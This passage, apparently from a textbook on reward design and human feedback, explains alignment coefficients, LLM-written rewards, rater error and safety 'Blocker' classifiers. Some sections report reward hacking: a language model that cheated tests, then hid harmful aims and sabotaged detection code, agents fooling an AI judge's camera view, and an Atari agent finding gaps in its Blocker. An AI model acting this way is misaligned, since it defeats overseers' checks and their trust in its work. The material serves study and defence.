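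P counts the pairs of examples that the reward and the person rank in the same order, and Q counts those they rank in opposite orders. X₀ counts pairs tied only under the reward, and Y₀ counts pairs tied only in the person's ranking. The result is 1 for full agreement and −1 for complete reversal.

The paper's example is a car that earns 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A fourth option is to drive with a 10 per cent chance of crashing, which earns 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 on average. The reward ranks this risky drive above staying parked, but most people would rank it below. They would agree with the reward on the other five of the six pairs, so σ = (5 − 1)/6 ≈ 0.67. Knox and colleagues found the same fault in published driving rewards, and comparing the rankings reveals it before anyone trains a car.

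The coefficient counts every pair equally, however much harm a wrong order could do. Twelve examples make 66 pairs, and a reward that misordered only the pair where a mistake is dangerous would score 0.97. A designer who relies on the score should also look at which pairs disagree. Potential-based shaping leaves the coefficient unchanged as long as the compared examples have the same distribution of starting states.

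In the 2025 study, the 11 practitioners who chose between gridworld rewards on an expert's behalf could see the expert's ranking of 12 examples. Each made choices with the rewards alone, with the coefficient added, and with the coefficient plus a chart of the two rankings. They picked the reward that trained better agents 65 per cent of the time with the rewards alone, 93 per cent with the coefficient and 95 per cent with the coefficient and chart. With the rewards alone, 55 per cent of the practitioners did no better than chance. They reported a lower mental workload with the coefficient and seemed to work faster, but the difference in speed was not statistically significant, and the times did not include the work of producing the ranking.

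The researchers generated the study's "expert" ranking from the task's exact score, not from a human expert's judgment, so the coefficient was computed from a ranking without errors. A real person's ranking would contain errors, and a reward could score well by reproducing them.

Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) partly addressed this problem in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*. One of the researchers chose the better landing in each of 148 pairs of video clips from Lunar Lander, a game in which a spacecraft must land between two flags. Eleven practitioners watched 15 of the pairs, then tuned the game's eight reward weights to match the researcher's preferences. All eleven could see the return their weights gave each clip, and six also saw the coefficient after every change.

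Agents trained on the final rewards landed on the pad 63 per cent of the time in the group with the coefficient and 20 per cent of the time in the group without it. Muslimani and colleagues report this difference as significant, but the groups were tiny. The control group had five people and its standard error was also 20 points, which is possible only if one person wrote a reward that nearly always worked and the other four wrote rewards that almost never did. If one more of those rewards had worked as well, the group's average would have doubled. People with the coefficient reported 30 per cent less workload but still adjusted their weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 in the control group. Muslimani and colleagues then trained a reward model directly from the preferences.

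Both studies gave participants a fixed list of reward terms, so they could not test whether people would choose the right terms. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, describe a procedure for choosing them. The designer lists objectives and keeps asking why each one matters, which reveals, for example, that "avoid traffic" and "avoid construction" are both ways of saving time. The designer then finds a measurable quantity for each basic objective and drops the redundant ones. To set the weights, a person answers a series of "would you rather" questions about hypothetical outcomes, and each answer rules out a large part of the remaining possible weights.

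Shi and Knox prove that their proposed method needs few questions, but they report no experiment. The method is efficient because each answer permanently excludes every set of weights that conflicts with it, but this also means that one careless answer can exclude the right weights.

### Language models that write the reward

Language models can now do much of the trial and error in writing reward functions. In Eureka, a method published in 2024, the model receives a description of the task and the simulator's source code, and writes a batch of reward functions as short programs. Eureka trains an agent with each program and keeps the program whose agent scores best on the task. The model then receives a summary of how each term of that reward changed during training, and writes a new batch.

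*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) shows one such round, for a robot arm that has to press a button. The model wrote eight rewards, all of which ran without errors. After a million steps of training on each, the agents' success rates ranged from 0 to 89 per cent. Eureka kept the best reward and asked the model to improve it.

The paper introduces BIRD, a benchmark that puts 14 methods of this kind into a common format. The researchers compared six of them on 21 simulated robot tasks, with Claude Opus 5 writing the rewards. Most searches trained 40 agents, in five rounds of eight. Later rounds brought smaller gains, probably because the model mostly adjusted the weights of terms already in the reward. Only four of the 30 refinements they tested clearly helped, and those were simple ones, such as summarising the feedback.

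In these methods, people no longer write the reward, but they must still write the task description and choose the score used to select rewards. To check whether a high score meant good behaviour, two of the researchers rated how fully the agent had completed its task in 257 video clips. The table compares their ratings with the benchmarks' scores, both on a scale from 0 to 1. A correlation of 1 would mean that the clips were in the same order whether ranked by rating or by benchmark score.

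| Benchmark | Clips | Average benchmark score | Average human rating | Correlation (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World (robot arm, simple objects) | 79 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.78 (0.60 to 0.89) |
| Gym MuJoCo (simple simulated bodies) | 41 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.57 (0.38 to 0.72) |
| Assistax (robot arm helping a patient) | 70 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.36 (0.00 to 0.76) |
| HumanoidBench (walking and crawling) | 67 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.26 (0.04 to 0.47) |

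The two low correlations seem to have opposite causes. On Assistax the raters were too generous. They saw the arm reach the patient and hold a sensible pose, but from the camera's distance they often couldn't tell whether the tool was touching the right place. On HumanoidBench the problem was the benchmark's hand-written reward, which is given for staying upright and moving forward at the right speed. The agents got it by flailing. Nine of the 67 filmed agents earned at least three quarters of the full reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. The researchers then hand-programmed one controller to hop along facing backwards and another to rock in place, and both earned about as much.

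In the most alarming clip, from an Assistax task, a robot scratches a patient's itch. The agent scored well on the benchmark's supplied reward, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons of force, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. A person watching the video can't see how hard the robot is pressing. The same agent scored badly on a separate Assistax reward meant to reflect human preferences.

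These figures are rough because there were only two raters, both study authors, and the interval for Assistax includes zero. The raters agreed fairly well about completion (a correlation of 0.83) but much less about whether the behaviour looked natural (0.54). Still, a single clip is enough to show that a high-scoring agent can hurt someone.

Some methods replace the benchmark score with a second AI model that judges the video. For low-scoring clips, this judge's scores were about as close to the benchmark as those of the human raters. For high-scoring clips, its average error nearly doubled, to about 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the human error stayed near 0.23. The judge is therefore weakest at telling good agents from very good ones, a distinction that a search relies on in its later rounds.

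An AI judge also makes the search easier to mislead. It sees 20 frames from each recorded run, and the search keeps whichever reward produced the best-looking frames. An agent can win if it only appears to touch the right spot from the camera's angle, much as the parcel robot did by photographing the good side of the box. During the study, the judge scored some clips in which the camera view hid the outcome. People who inspected the clips noticed this, and the team filmed them again.

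More detailed instructions do not reliably help a language model write a better-aligned reward. In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) asked a language model to write rewards for setting pandemic restrictions, dosing insulin and driving on a highway. Even when the model received an extremely detailed description of the true reward, the reward it wrote was often no better aligned, as measured by the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, than one written with no description.

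Splitting the job into two steps worked better. First, two language models, one playing a stakeholder and the other a facilitator, agreed on a short list of measurable quantities, such as the share of the population in critical condition. A separate step then set the weights on those quantities from choices between imagined outcomes that differed in at most two of them. The choices came from a known reward or another language model, so these experiments don't show how well people would answer.

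People care how an agent does a task, and often in what order, as well as whether it finishes. *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (Qian, Diaz and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write two rewards, one for choosing the next subtask and one for carrying it out. The first can depend on the previous subtask, so a campus robot could earn more reward for delivering medicine before mail. A reward based only on the robot's current position and action cannot express that preference. Qian and colleagues report that agents trained this way followed instructions more closely than agents with a single reward.

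### Tests and grading rubrics

Developers also use reinforcement learning to train language models, and they write much of that reward by hand too, though rarely as a formula. For a programming task, the designer writes tests, and the model earns 1 if its program passes them and 0 if it fails. For open-ended questions, where no program can check the answer, the designer may write a rubric, which is a list of criteria with points attached. A grader, usually another language model, decides which criteria the answer meets, and the reward is the total of their points.

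Tests and rubrics are both proxy rewards with the weaknesses already described. If the tests for a sorting program check only three lists, a program that stores the three sorted lists and prints the right one earns full marks without sorting anything. A rubric that gives five points for naming the correct diagnosis, with no penalty for wrong ones, rewards listing as many diseases as possible. In the terms of inverse reward design, the tests are good evidence of what the designer wants on those three lists, but it is a mistake to treat them as a definition of the whole task.

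Designers can write more tests or deduct points for wrong diagnoses, but they first have to think of how a model might exploit the reward. Rubrics add a second source of error, since the grader may misjudge whether an answer meets a criterion. The model in training can then earn a higher reward by writing answers that the grader tends to overrate, even if every criterion is sensible.

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, November 2025) examines what else a model learns when it learns to cheat on tests. The Anthropic researchers started with a model that had received only its initial training on text. They taught it about ways to cheat, either through extra training documents or through its instructions. They then trained it on real programming tasks from Anthropic's production training, chosen because the tests were known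 to be vulnerable. One way to cheat was to make the program exit with a success code before any test could fail.

The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. At about the same point in training, it began to misbehave in ways that no test had rewarded. When they asked about its goals, half of its responses contained reasoning about how to hide harmful aims behind a friendly answer. When they asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code 12 per cent of the time. Further safety training on ordinary conversations made it behave well in conversation, but some of the misbehaviour persisted when it worked on longer tasks with tools.

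The researchers added a line to the training instructions telling the model that cheating on these tasks was acceptable, a technique they call inoculation prompting. The model still cheated more than 99 per cent of the time, but its wider misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 per cent. Their explanation is that text written by people links cheating with other bad conduct, so a model that learns to cheat against its instructions picks up the rest as well, and that permission to cheat weakens this link.

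The team supplied the tricks and picked tasks where those tricks would work, so the percentages do not estimate how often ordinary training goes wrong. Inoculation does not repair the reward, since the model still produces programs that pass the tests without doing the job. Preventing the cheating also stopped the wider misbehaviour, as did safety training that covered more kinds of situations than conversation.

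## Teaching by scores and comparisons

Some behaviour is easier to recognise than to define. Few people could write a reward function for a backflip, but almost anyone can tell a good backflip from a fall. A rater can use this ability to train an agent by scoring its behaviour as it happens or by picking the better of two recorded clips.

### Scoring behaviour as it happens

Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, had people train agents by pressing one key for approval and another for disapproval. Their method, TAMER, treats these key presses as scores, which the agent learns to predict. If the trainer presses a key after an action, the agent moves its prediction closer to the score. The prediction stays the same if the trainer presses nothing, because the trainer may have looked away or stopped. The agent then takes the action with the highest predicted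 score.

Knox and Stone assume that an attentive trainer has already considered an action's consequences when scoring it. A TAMER agent therefore treats the score as a judgment of what it has just done and does not add up future scores. It only has to work out which action the score was for.

Matching a score to the action it judges is hard when actions follow one another quickly. In Mountain Car, a simulated car rocks back and forth between two hills to build up speed, and the agent chooses an action about every 150 milliseconds. Knox and Stone assumed that the trainer's delay was equally likely to be anything from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds, and divided each score among recent actions accordingly. If a key press arrives at the end of an action, that action gets no credit, the one before it gets 25 per cent, and the two before that get 37.5 per cent each.

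Nine people trained agents to play Tetris, and by the third game the agents were clearing about 66 lines on average. One method that learned without a trainer took about 120 games to reach 50 lines. Other methods eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, but only after thousands of games. Most of the trainers had stopped by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could teach their agents any more. In Mountain Car, agents with the five best trainers consistently beat the two agents that learned alone, while agents with the five worst trainers did slightly worse than the better of those two. Trainers without a computer science background did at least as well as the others.

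### Why the same action earns praise and then blame

Knox and Stone suspected that trainers raise their standards as an agent improves, but did not test this. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues tested it in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017). They asked online workers to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without walking on green ones. They told each participant that the dog was "bad", "alright" or "good" at this, and showed it making two attempts that fitted the description. On the third attempt, every dog took the same safe but roundabout route.

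Participants scored each step from −50 (scolding and a mild electric shock) to 50 (praise and treats), and their scores for the same step depended on what they had seen the dog do earlier. The average score for the first step of the third attempt was 9.8 if the dog had previously walked over the green squares, −18.3 if it had taken the roundabout route, and −10.8 if it had taken the shortest one.

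Scores like these cause trouble if a learning algorithm adds them up as ordinary reward. Suppose the trainer of the campus robot gives it 1 point whenever it turns towards the right door and nothing when it turns away. The robot can then keep earning points by turning back and forth, much as the simulated bicycle did by riding in circles. MacGlashan and colleagues cite earlier research in which this kind of loop, called a positive reward cycle, often appeared. The problem gets worse if the trainer's standards rise. If praise fades once the robot drives well, the robot can raise its total score by driving badly for a while and then improving again, even though the trainer scores honestly throughout.

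MacGlashan and colleagues' own method, COACH, treats a score as a comment on the current policy. The comment should roughly match the action's advantage, a standard quantity in reinforcement learning:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q(s, a) is the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows its current policy. V(s) is the return it can expect if it follows that policy from s onward. Suppose walking over the green squares is worth 0 to the dog, the roundabout route 6, and the shortest route 10. Taking the roundabout route then has an advantage of 6 for a dog that always walks over the green squares, and −4 for a dog that always takes the shortest route. The advantage is zero for a dog that already takes the roundabout route, so the formula does not explain why participants, who seem to have expected that dog to improve, punished it.

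COACH then changes the policy directly:

θ ← θ + α f ∇ log π(a | s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the policy chooses action a in state s, θ stands for the policy's adjustable numbers, f is the trainer's score, and α scales each change to θ. A positive score makes the action more likely, and a negative score makes it less likely. Learning stops when the trainer is satisfied and stops scoring.

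One of the researchers used COACH to train a small wheeled robot, which chose an action from its camera image every 33 milliseconds. The robot learned five behaviours, such as following a ball, in under two minutes each. With TAMER, it learned only the three simpler ones and tended to forget them. In one demonstration with TAMER, the trainer gave many quick rewards for staying still near the ball. When the trainer later gave a single reward for staying still, the robot drove off, because the reward was much smaller than TAMER had learned to predict. In COACH, any positive reward strengthens the behaviour. The trainer knew how COACH worked, so the result shows what the method can do with a skilled teacher.

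*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) extended COACH to learn from raw pixels in Minecraft. But Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, found that COACH can learn a worse policy than it should, even when the scores follow the advantage. They proposed a variant, E-COACH, and proved that it converges.

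Both methods need someone to watch the agent as it learns. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) says that tired trainers give less feedback and that its quality falls. It also cites evidence that people give less praise once the agent starts doing what they want, so scores may drop because the trainer is bored or because the agent is succeeding.

### Choosing the better of two clips

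An agent that needs thousands of hours of practice cannot have a person score all of it. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, had people judge a small sample and trained a reward model to judge the rest. Three processes run at the same time:

1. The agent practises, and an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm trains it to maximise the reward that the model predicts.
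2. The system cuts clips of one to two seconds from this practice and shows them to a rater in pairs. The rater picks the better clip, calls them equal, or says that they can't be compared.
3. The reward model trains on all the answers collected so far, and the agent continues with the updated model.

The reward model predicts a reward for every step, but the rater only compares whole clips. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, connects the two. If R_A and R_B are the sums of the rewards in clips A and B, the probability that the rater prefers A is

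P(A) = exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R_A − R_B)))

Only the gap between the two sums matters. Equal sums give 50 per cent, and a gap of 1 gives 73 per cent. Similarly, the difference between two chess players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other.

Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual answers as probable as possible. The loss for each pair is −log P, where P is the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. The loss is 0.31 if the model gave the chosen clip a probability of 73 per cent, and 1.31 if it gave 27 per cent. In the second case, training raises the predicted rewards in the chosen clip relative to the other. A tie counts as half a vote for each clip.

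Christiano and colleagues tried this on eight simulated robot tasks with 700 human comparisons each, and the agents came close to those trained on the true reward. Depending on the task, a human comparison was between half as useful and just as useful as one from an error-free program. With 5,500 comparisons per game, agents learned most of seven Atari games, though often less well than with the real score. In a driving game, the agent did better with human judgements than a standard algorithm did with the score, because raters rewarded any progress towards overtaking. In Q*bert, the agent never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. The researchers also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of their own time.

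The results with human raters are rough, because each robot task had only one such run, and one of the researchers did the rating for two of the tasks. Even so, the method saved a lot of labour. Contractors took three to five seconds per comparison, each task took between 30 minutes and five hours of human time, and people judged less than 1 per cent of what the agents did.

People had to keep comparing clips during training. When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the beginning, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score, and kept up the same rally indefinitely. The reward model had learned only part of the task from the early clips. A follow-up paper, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), added recordings of people playing, so the agent had something to learn from at the start.

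Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons because they found that people gave them more consistently than scores. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) supports this for experts judging aesthetic quality. When the experts made comparisons, each one's ranking correlated with the group's at between 0.78 and 0.92. When they gave scores from 1 to 5, the range was 0.71 to 0.87, partly because they used the scale differently. One expert gave a 1 or a 5 only 10 per cent of the time, and another did so 81 per cent of the time. But comparing takes longer. In *Rating-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023), 20 people gave about 14 ratings a minute when rating and 8.7 comparisons a minute when comparing.

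### What errors do to the learned reward

Suppose the true returns of two clips of the campus robot differ by 1, and raters follow the Bradley–Terry model, so they prefer the better clip 73.1 per cent of the time. If raters press the wrong button for a random 10 per cent of the labels, the better clip wins 0.9 × 73.1 + 0.1 × 26.9 = 68.5 per cent of the time. A reward model that doesn't allow for these mistakes will estimate the gap as 0.78 instead of 1, because a gap of 0.78 gives 68.5 per cent under Bradley–Terry.

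| True gap | Better clip wins, no errors | Better clip wins, 10% of labels reversed | Inferred gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 68.5% | 0.78 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 80.5% | 1.42 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 89.5% | 2.14 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 90.0% | 2.20 |

Random errors in the comparisons don't change the order of the clips, but they shrink large gaps in reward far more than small ones, which can make an agent reckless. Suppose a safe delivery is 1 better than waiting at the kerb, and a collision is 5 worse than waiting. Crossing is then worthwhile if the chance of a collision is below one in six, or 17 per cent. If the reward model learns gaps of 0.78 and 2.14 instead, the robot will cross whenever the chance is below 27 per cent.

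An error that raters share can reverse the ranking of two clips. Suppose clip A shows a careful delivery and clip B a faster one in which the robot crushes the side of the parcel facing away from the camera. A is better by 1 point, but raters can't see the damage, which lowers B's score by 2 points, so to them B looks better by 1. They choose B 73 per cent of the time, and the reward model learns that B is better by 1 point. Collecting ten times as many labels will only make this wrong estimate more precise, and the robot can learn to exploit the error, as in the example of the doorstep photographs.

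### What people judge when they compare clips

The Bradley–Terry formula needs some measure of how good each clip is. Christiano and colleagues used the sum of the rewards within the clip. But a clip may start or end in a good or bad position, and a viewer will usually notice. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people judge the quality of the decisions instead. Their measure is called regret. In a task without chance events, it is

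regret = V(start) − (rewards in the clip + V(end))

V is the best return available from a position, so regret is how much the agent has lost by its choices. The campus robot, for example, loses 1 point per step until it reaches the door. In one short clip it takes two steps towards the door, and in another it takes two steps away. The rewards add up to −2 in both, so a model based on reward alone predicts that raters will split evenly. The regret is 0 for the first clip and 4 for the second, because the robot has used two steps and now needs two more to get back to where it started. A model based on regret therefore predicts that about 98 per cent of raters will choose the first clip.

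To test which model fits people better, Knox and colleagues taught online workers a game in which a van collects coins, avoids sheep and drives to a destination. After removing people who had misunderstood the game, they had 1,812 comparisons from 50 participants. Regret predicted the choices better than summed reward did, with an average loss of 0.57 against 0.62; guessing would give 0.69. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 57, 54 and 50 per cent for a participant's actual answer, so regret's advantage is real but modest.

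The choice of model also affects what an algorithm can learn. Suppose every clip has the same length and we add 2 to the reward for each step. Both clips in a pair gain the same amount, so the summed-reward model predicts the same preferences. But the robot now earns 1 point per step instead of losing 1, so its best policy is never to reach the door. An algorithm using this model therefore can't learn from the comparisons whether the robot should hurry to the door or wander for ever. An algorithm using the regret model can, because walking away from the door is a mistake under the original reward but not under the new one. Christiano and colleagues had removed early endings from their tasks for another reason, and this also avoided the problem.

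With little training data, the regret model more often produced a van that drove near-optimally, but with plenty of data both models did. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) points out that many methods still learn from real human choices as if those choices reflected summed reward.

### How often raters agree

Raters often disagree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of chatbot answers twice, three days apart, and preferred the same answer 68 per cent of the time. They did so 74 per cent of the time when they had first called one answer much better, and 59 per cent when they had called it slightly better. If each person had a fixed opinion and picked the wrong answer a fifth of the time, their two choices would match 0.8² + 0.2² = 68 per cent of the time. An error rate of a fifth is twice the rate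 in the example above. With only 75 comparisons, though, the true rate of agreement could easily be 10 points higher or lower, and some of the changes must reflect answers that were close in quality rather than mistakes.

Agreement between people varies with the task. In *RideWay* (2026), two raters compared how efficiently AI agents had used software tools, and agreed on 78 per cent of 23 pairs. In the data that *Whose Gold?* (2026) examines, two experts judging the same item disagreed 50.1 per cent of the time. The AI models under test still ranked the same whether the labels came from experts or from ordinary online workers. Averages over many items can hide a lot of disagreement, but a reward model trains on individual items.

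Hiring experts does not settle such disputes, and some experts disagree on principle. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) found that specialists rating the safety of mental-health chatbots followed different clinical philosophies, and argued that averaging their scores cannot resolve this. Better instructions helped in *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), where experts paid $250 an hour had merely understood the task differently. The researchers told them to concentrate on major errors, among other changes, and full agreement about whether an answer was correct rose from 61 to 75 per cent.

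High agreement can also result from how raters are selected. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes how OpenAI chose raters for InstructGPT, its 2022 language model. The company generally rejected applicants who agreed with its researchers less than 75 per cent of the time. This makes the labels more consistent, but, as OpenAI acknowledged, they also reflect the researchers' preferences.

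The evidence on time pressure is weaker. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning Agent with EEG-based Implicit Human Feedback* (2020) asked people who had labelled a game-playing agent's actions how much time they needed. Most said 1.5 to 3 seconds per action, or longer. Of those who had 1.5 seconds, 64 per cent expected to be less accurate with one second, but these answers are opinions, not measured error rates. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) recorded how raters read pairs of answers and found that those who agreed with each other were more likely to have re-read something. But those who went back and forth between the two answers were more likely to disagree, so extra time may also be a sign of a hard question.

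### Sharing the work with AI judges and automatic checks

By 2025 and 2026, developers could divide these judgements among people, AI models and ordinary programs. Programs run the tests and AI models grade open-ended answers, while people write the instructions, give their preferences on matters of taste, and check samples of the models' grades.

*RideWay* used all three. A panel of AI judges decided whether each agent had completed its task, and people who had not seen the verdicts rechecked 75 of them and agreed with 68. All seven disagreements involved agents from the lower two of the four model groups, so a check of only the top two groups would have found none. A formula for efficiency did less well, agreeing with one rater on 52 per cent of the 23 pairs and with the other on 61 per cent, while the raters agreed with each other on 78 per cent.

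AI judges can also supply the training data for a reward model. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026), they labelled answers to legal questions for qualities such as correctness and completeness, and a fixed procedure turned these labels into preferences between pairs of answers. When the researchers used labels from different judges, 92 per cent of the pairs kept the same preferred answer and only 1.2 per cent reversed. AI judges may agree partly because they make the same mistakes. *Whose Gold?* tested three judges, and all agreed more often with the majority of ordinary workers than with the majority of experts, by 4 to 7 percentage points. A developer who checked these judges only against ordinary workers would overestimate how well they match experts.

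These are published research projects, and commercial developers may divide the work differently.

### Remedies for unreliable judgements

The simplest remedy for rater error is to ask more people. If each rater is wrong 10 per cent of the time, independently of the others, a majority of three is wrong only 2.8 per cent of the time. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech on TikTok, an expert relabelled 120 items and agreed with the ordinary raters' majority label on 88 per cent of them, and on 96 per cent of those where the raters had been unanimous. Unanimity is a useful sign that a label is right, at least on questions the expert also finds clear.

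Training a reward model on majority votes discards information about how close each choice was. If 73 per cent of raters prefer one clip to another, a majority of three will prefer it 82 per cent of the time, and the inferred reward gap grows from 1 to 1.5. Training on every individual vote avoids this.

More votes don't help when people err in the same direction. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, examined two collections of human judgements used to train language models and found that inconsistent answers leaned systematically one way. Removing the least consistent raters changed the majority verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6 per cent of prompts. The original verdicts clearly depended on which raters were included, though the new ones weren't necessarily right, since a rater can be consistently wrong.

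Another remedy is to have the model allow for wrong labels. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10 per cent chance that the rater answers at random. Half of those random answers will be right by luck, so this amounts to 5 per cent wrong labels. If the assumed rate is correct, the model can fully undo the shrinkage. In the earlier example, where 10 per cent of labels were reversed, (68.5 − 10) / 0.8 recovers the original 73.1 per cent.

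The error rate can also differ between people. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) describes a way to measure it. Each participant received five known reward functions and gave five comparisons and five demonstrations for each, so the researchers could see how closely the answers followed the rewards. This method works when the test resembles the real task. It would not reveal the crushed parcel unless the test's designer already knew to include hidden damage.

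Developers can also train raters to follow the preference model. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, taught people to compare clips of the delivery van by either summed reward or regret. With ten people in each group, both kinds of training brought choices significantly closer to the intended model. Other participants had the same training but then judged clips from a new game with a spaceship. Training in summed reward still worked, but training in regret had no significant effect, perhaps because people found it tiring. Rewording the question helped in some cases. In all these experiments, the researchers first taught participants the true reward, which developers cannot do when they are using the comparisons to find out what that reward is.

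The last remedy is to ask raters about the pairs for which the reward model's predictions are least certain. Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models on different samples of the raters' answers and sent raters the pairs on which the models' predictions differed most. On some tasks this worked worse than choosing pairs at random, possibly because pairs that are hard for the models are also hard for people, who then make more errors.

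Disagreement between models also can't reveal a mistake that all of them have learned. If every rater missed the crushed side of the parcel, all three models will rank the fast delivery higher with high confidence, and the system will stop sending such deliveries to raters. Random checks would show them to raters again, but a rater would have to open the parcel to find the damage.

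## Blocking dangerous actions during training

A rater judges behaviour after it has happened, which is too late to stop a robot from hitting a cyclist. A supervisor can block a dangerous action before it takes effect, but an agent may take millions of actions while it learns, and nobody can watch them all. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) had people block dangerous actions for a few hours, then trained a classifier, the Blocker, on those decisions. The Blocker then took over from the people.

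### How the Blocker learns the supervisor's job

The scheme builds on the protocol program of Abel and colleagues, which sits between the agent and its environment. Each step goes as follows:

1. The agent proposes an action, such as rolling off the kerb.
2. The supervisor looks at the situation and decides whether the action would be catastrophic.
3. If it would, the supervisor sends a safe action to the environment instead, such as waiting.
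4. The agent receives a large penalty in place of the usual reward.
5. The computer stores the situation, the proposed action and the supervisor's decision.

An action counts as catastrophic if the supervisor would never accept it, even from a beginner. A robot that moves slowly is only performing badly, so the supervisor doesn't intervene.

Without the penalty for the blocked action, a robot that tried to roll into the road would end up safe on the kerb and might learn that trying was harmless. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends that the agent also learn from the substitute action, because that action led to the next state.

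The Blocker receives an image of the situation and the proposed action, and estimates the probability that the supervisor would block the action. Once it does well on decisions held back from its training, the supervisor stops watching. The Blocker then checks every action and blocks any whose estimated probability is above a threshold.

Suppose the campus robot proposes 10,000 actions, 60 of them dangerous. With a threshold of 0.5, the Blocker might stop 57 of the dangerous actions and 20 safe ones. With a threshold of 0.05, it might stop all 60 and 900 safe ones. A false alarm delays the robot for a moment, while a missed catastrophe may kill someone, so the lower threshold is better. But if the Blocker stops nearly everything, the robot stays on the kerb and learns nothing. Saunders and colleagues suggest starting with a very low threshold and raising it until the agent can learn its task.

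The Blocker also needs a safe action to substitute, but the researchers didn't train it to choose one. In Pong, it always moved the paddle up, and in Space Invaders, it kept the agent's movement but removed the shot. In Road Runner, the agent had to choose again, with a penalty for each blocked choice. The Blocker never blocked the action it rated least dangerous, so the agent always had at least one option.

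### Results in three Atari games

Nothing in an Atari game is catastrophic, so the researchers chose one event to forbid in each game. In Pong, the agent's paddle must not go near the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, the agent must not shoot its own defensive barriers. In Road Runner, where a bird collects seed while a coyote chases it, the bird must not die on the first level. Without supervision, agents caused the forbidden event more than 10,000 times in each game.

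Two of the researchers acted as supervisors, watching every frame for about four and a half hours with the game slowed down. The Blocker then supervised at full speed for another 12 to 24 hours. There were no catastrophes in Pong or Space Invaders. In Road Runner, the death rate fell fiftyfold, from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame, but at the lower rate the bird still dies about 1,600 times in 16 million frames.

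Blocking did not seem to slow learning. Agents with a Blocker improved faster than agents that received penalties but no blocks, and they scored much better. The Pong Blocker also worked on agents that were not used to train it, stopping every catastrophe by agents with different designs and by one that the researchers had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone.

### How an agent got past the first Blocker

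Pong's forbidden zone is always in the same place, whereas the bird in Road Runner can die in many ways. If the bird dies at the right moment, it repeats part of the first level, where the agent earns more points than on the unfamiliar second level. The agent can therefore raise its score by finding a way to die that the Blocker doesn't recognise.

The first Road Runner Blocker worked well for most of the training run, but after 16 million frames the death rate rose almost to that of an agent with no supervision. Videos showed the bird running along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner, where it waited for the coyote. The Blocker presumably failed to recognise the danger because positions at the top look different from the rest of the game.

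Like the robot that photographed the good side of the parcel, the agent needed no concept of deception. Its random exploration was in effect a search for the Blocker's mistakes, and over millions of frames it was likely to find even rare ones. By then the supervisor had stopped watching and left the job to this classifier, which saved labour but was easier for the agent to manipulate than a person.

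Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels in the 20,000 frames they had used to train the Blocker. They found errors by reviewing episodes and by checking frames where the Blocker disagreed with the label. The retrained Blocker allowed an average of 0.0001 deaths per frame, compared with 0.002 for the first one. This twentyfold reduction took about 7 per cent more human time, so checking labels may be a better use of a supervisor's time than labelling more frames. The agent still died under the second Blocker, so it may have similar gaps.

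### Why a penalty alone was not enough

A designer might hope to do without the Blocker once the agent has learned to fear the penalty. Saunders and colleagues tested this by penalising catastrophic actions without blocking them. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than the best return an agent could earn in a whole episode, so causing a catastrophe never paid. These agents had far fewer catastrophes than unsupervised ones, but the rate levelled off above zero in all three games. (The Space Invaders result is harder to interpret, because that agent's algorithm limited every penalty to 1 point.)

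There were two likely explanations for why the Pong agent entered the forbidden zone. It chose its actions partly at random, so it might have entered by chance, or it might have forgotten the penalty. A neural network uses the same adjustable numbers in many situations, so learning about one situation can change its behaviour in another. Once the agent avoids the forbidden zone, its recent experience contains no penalties to correct such changes.

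The researchers switched off the randomness, the learning, or both in a trained Pong agent with a Blocker, and counted how often it attempted a catastrophe.

| How the agent picks actions | Attempts per episode, still learning | Attempts per episode, learning switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Partly at random | 0.012 | 0.003 |
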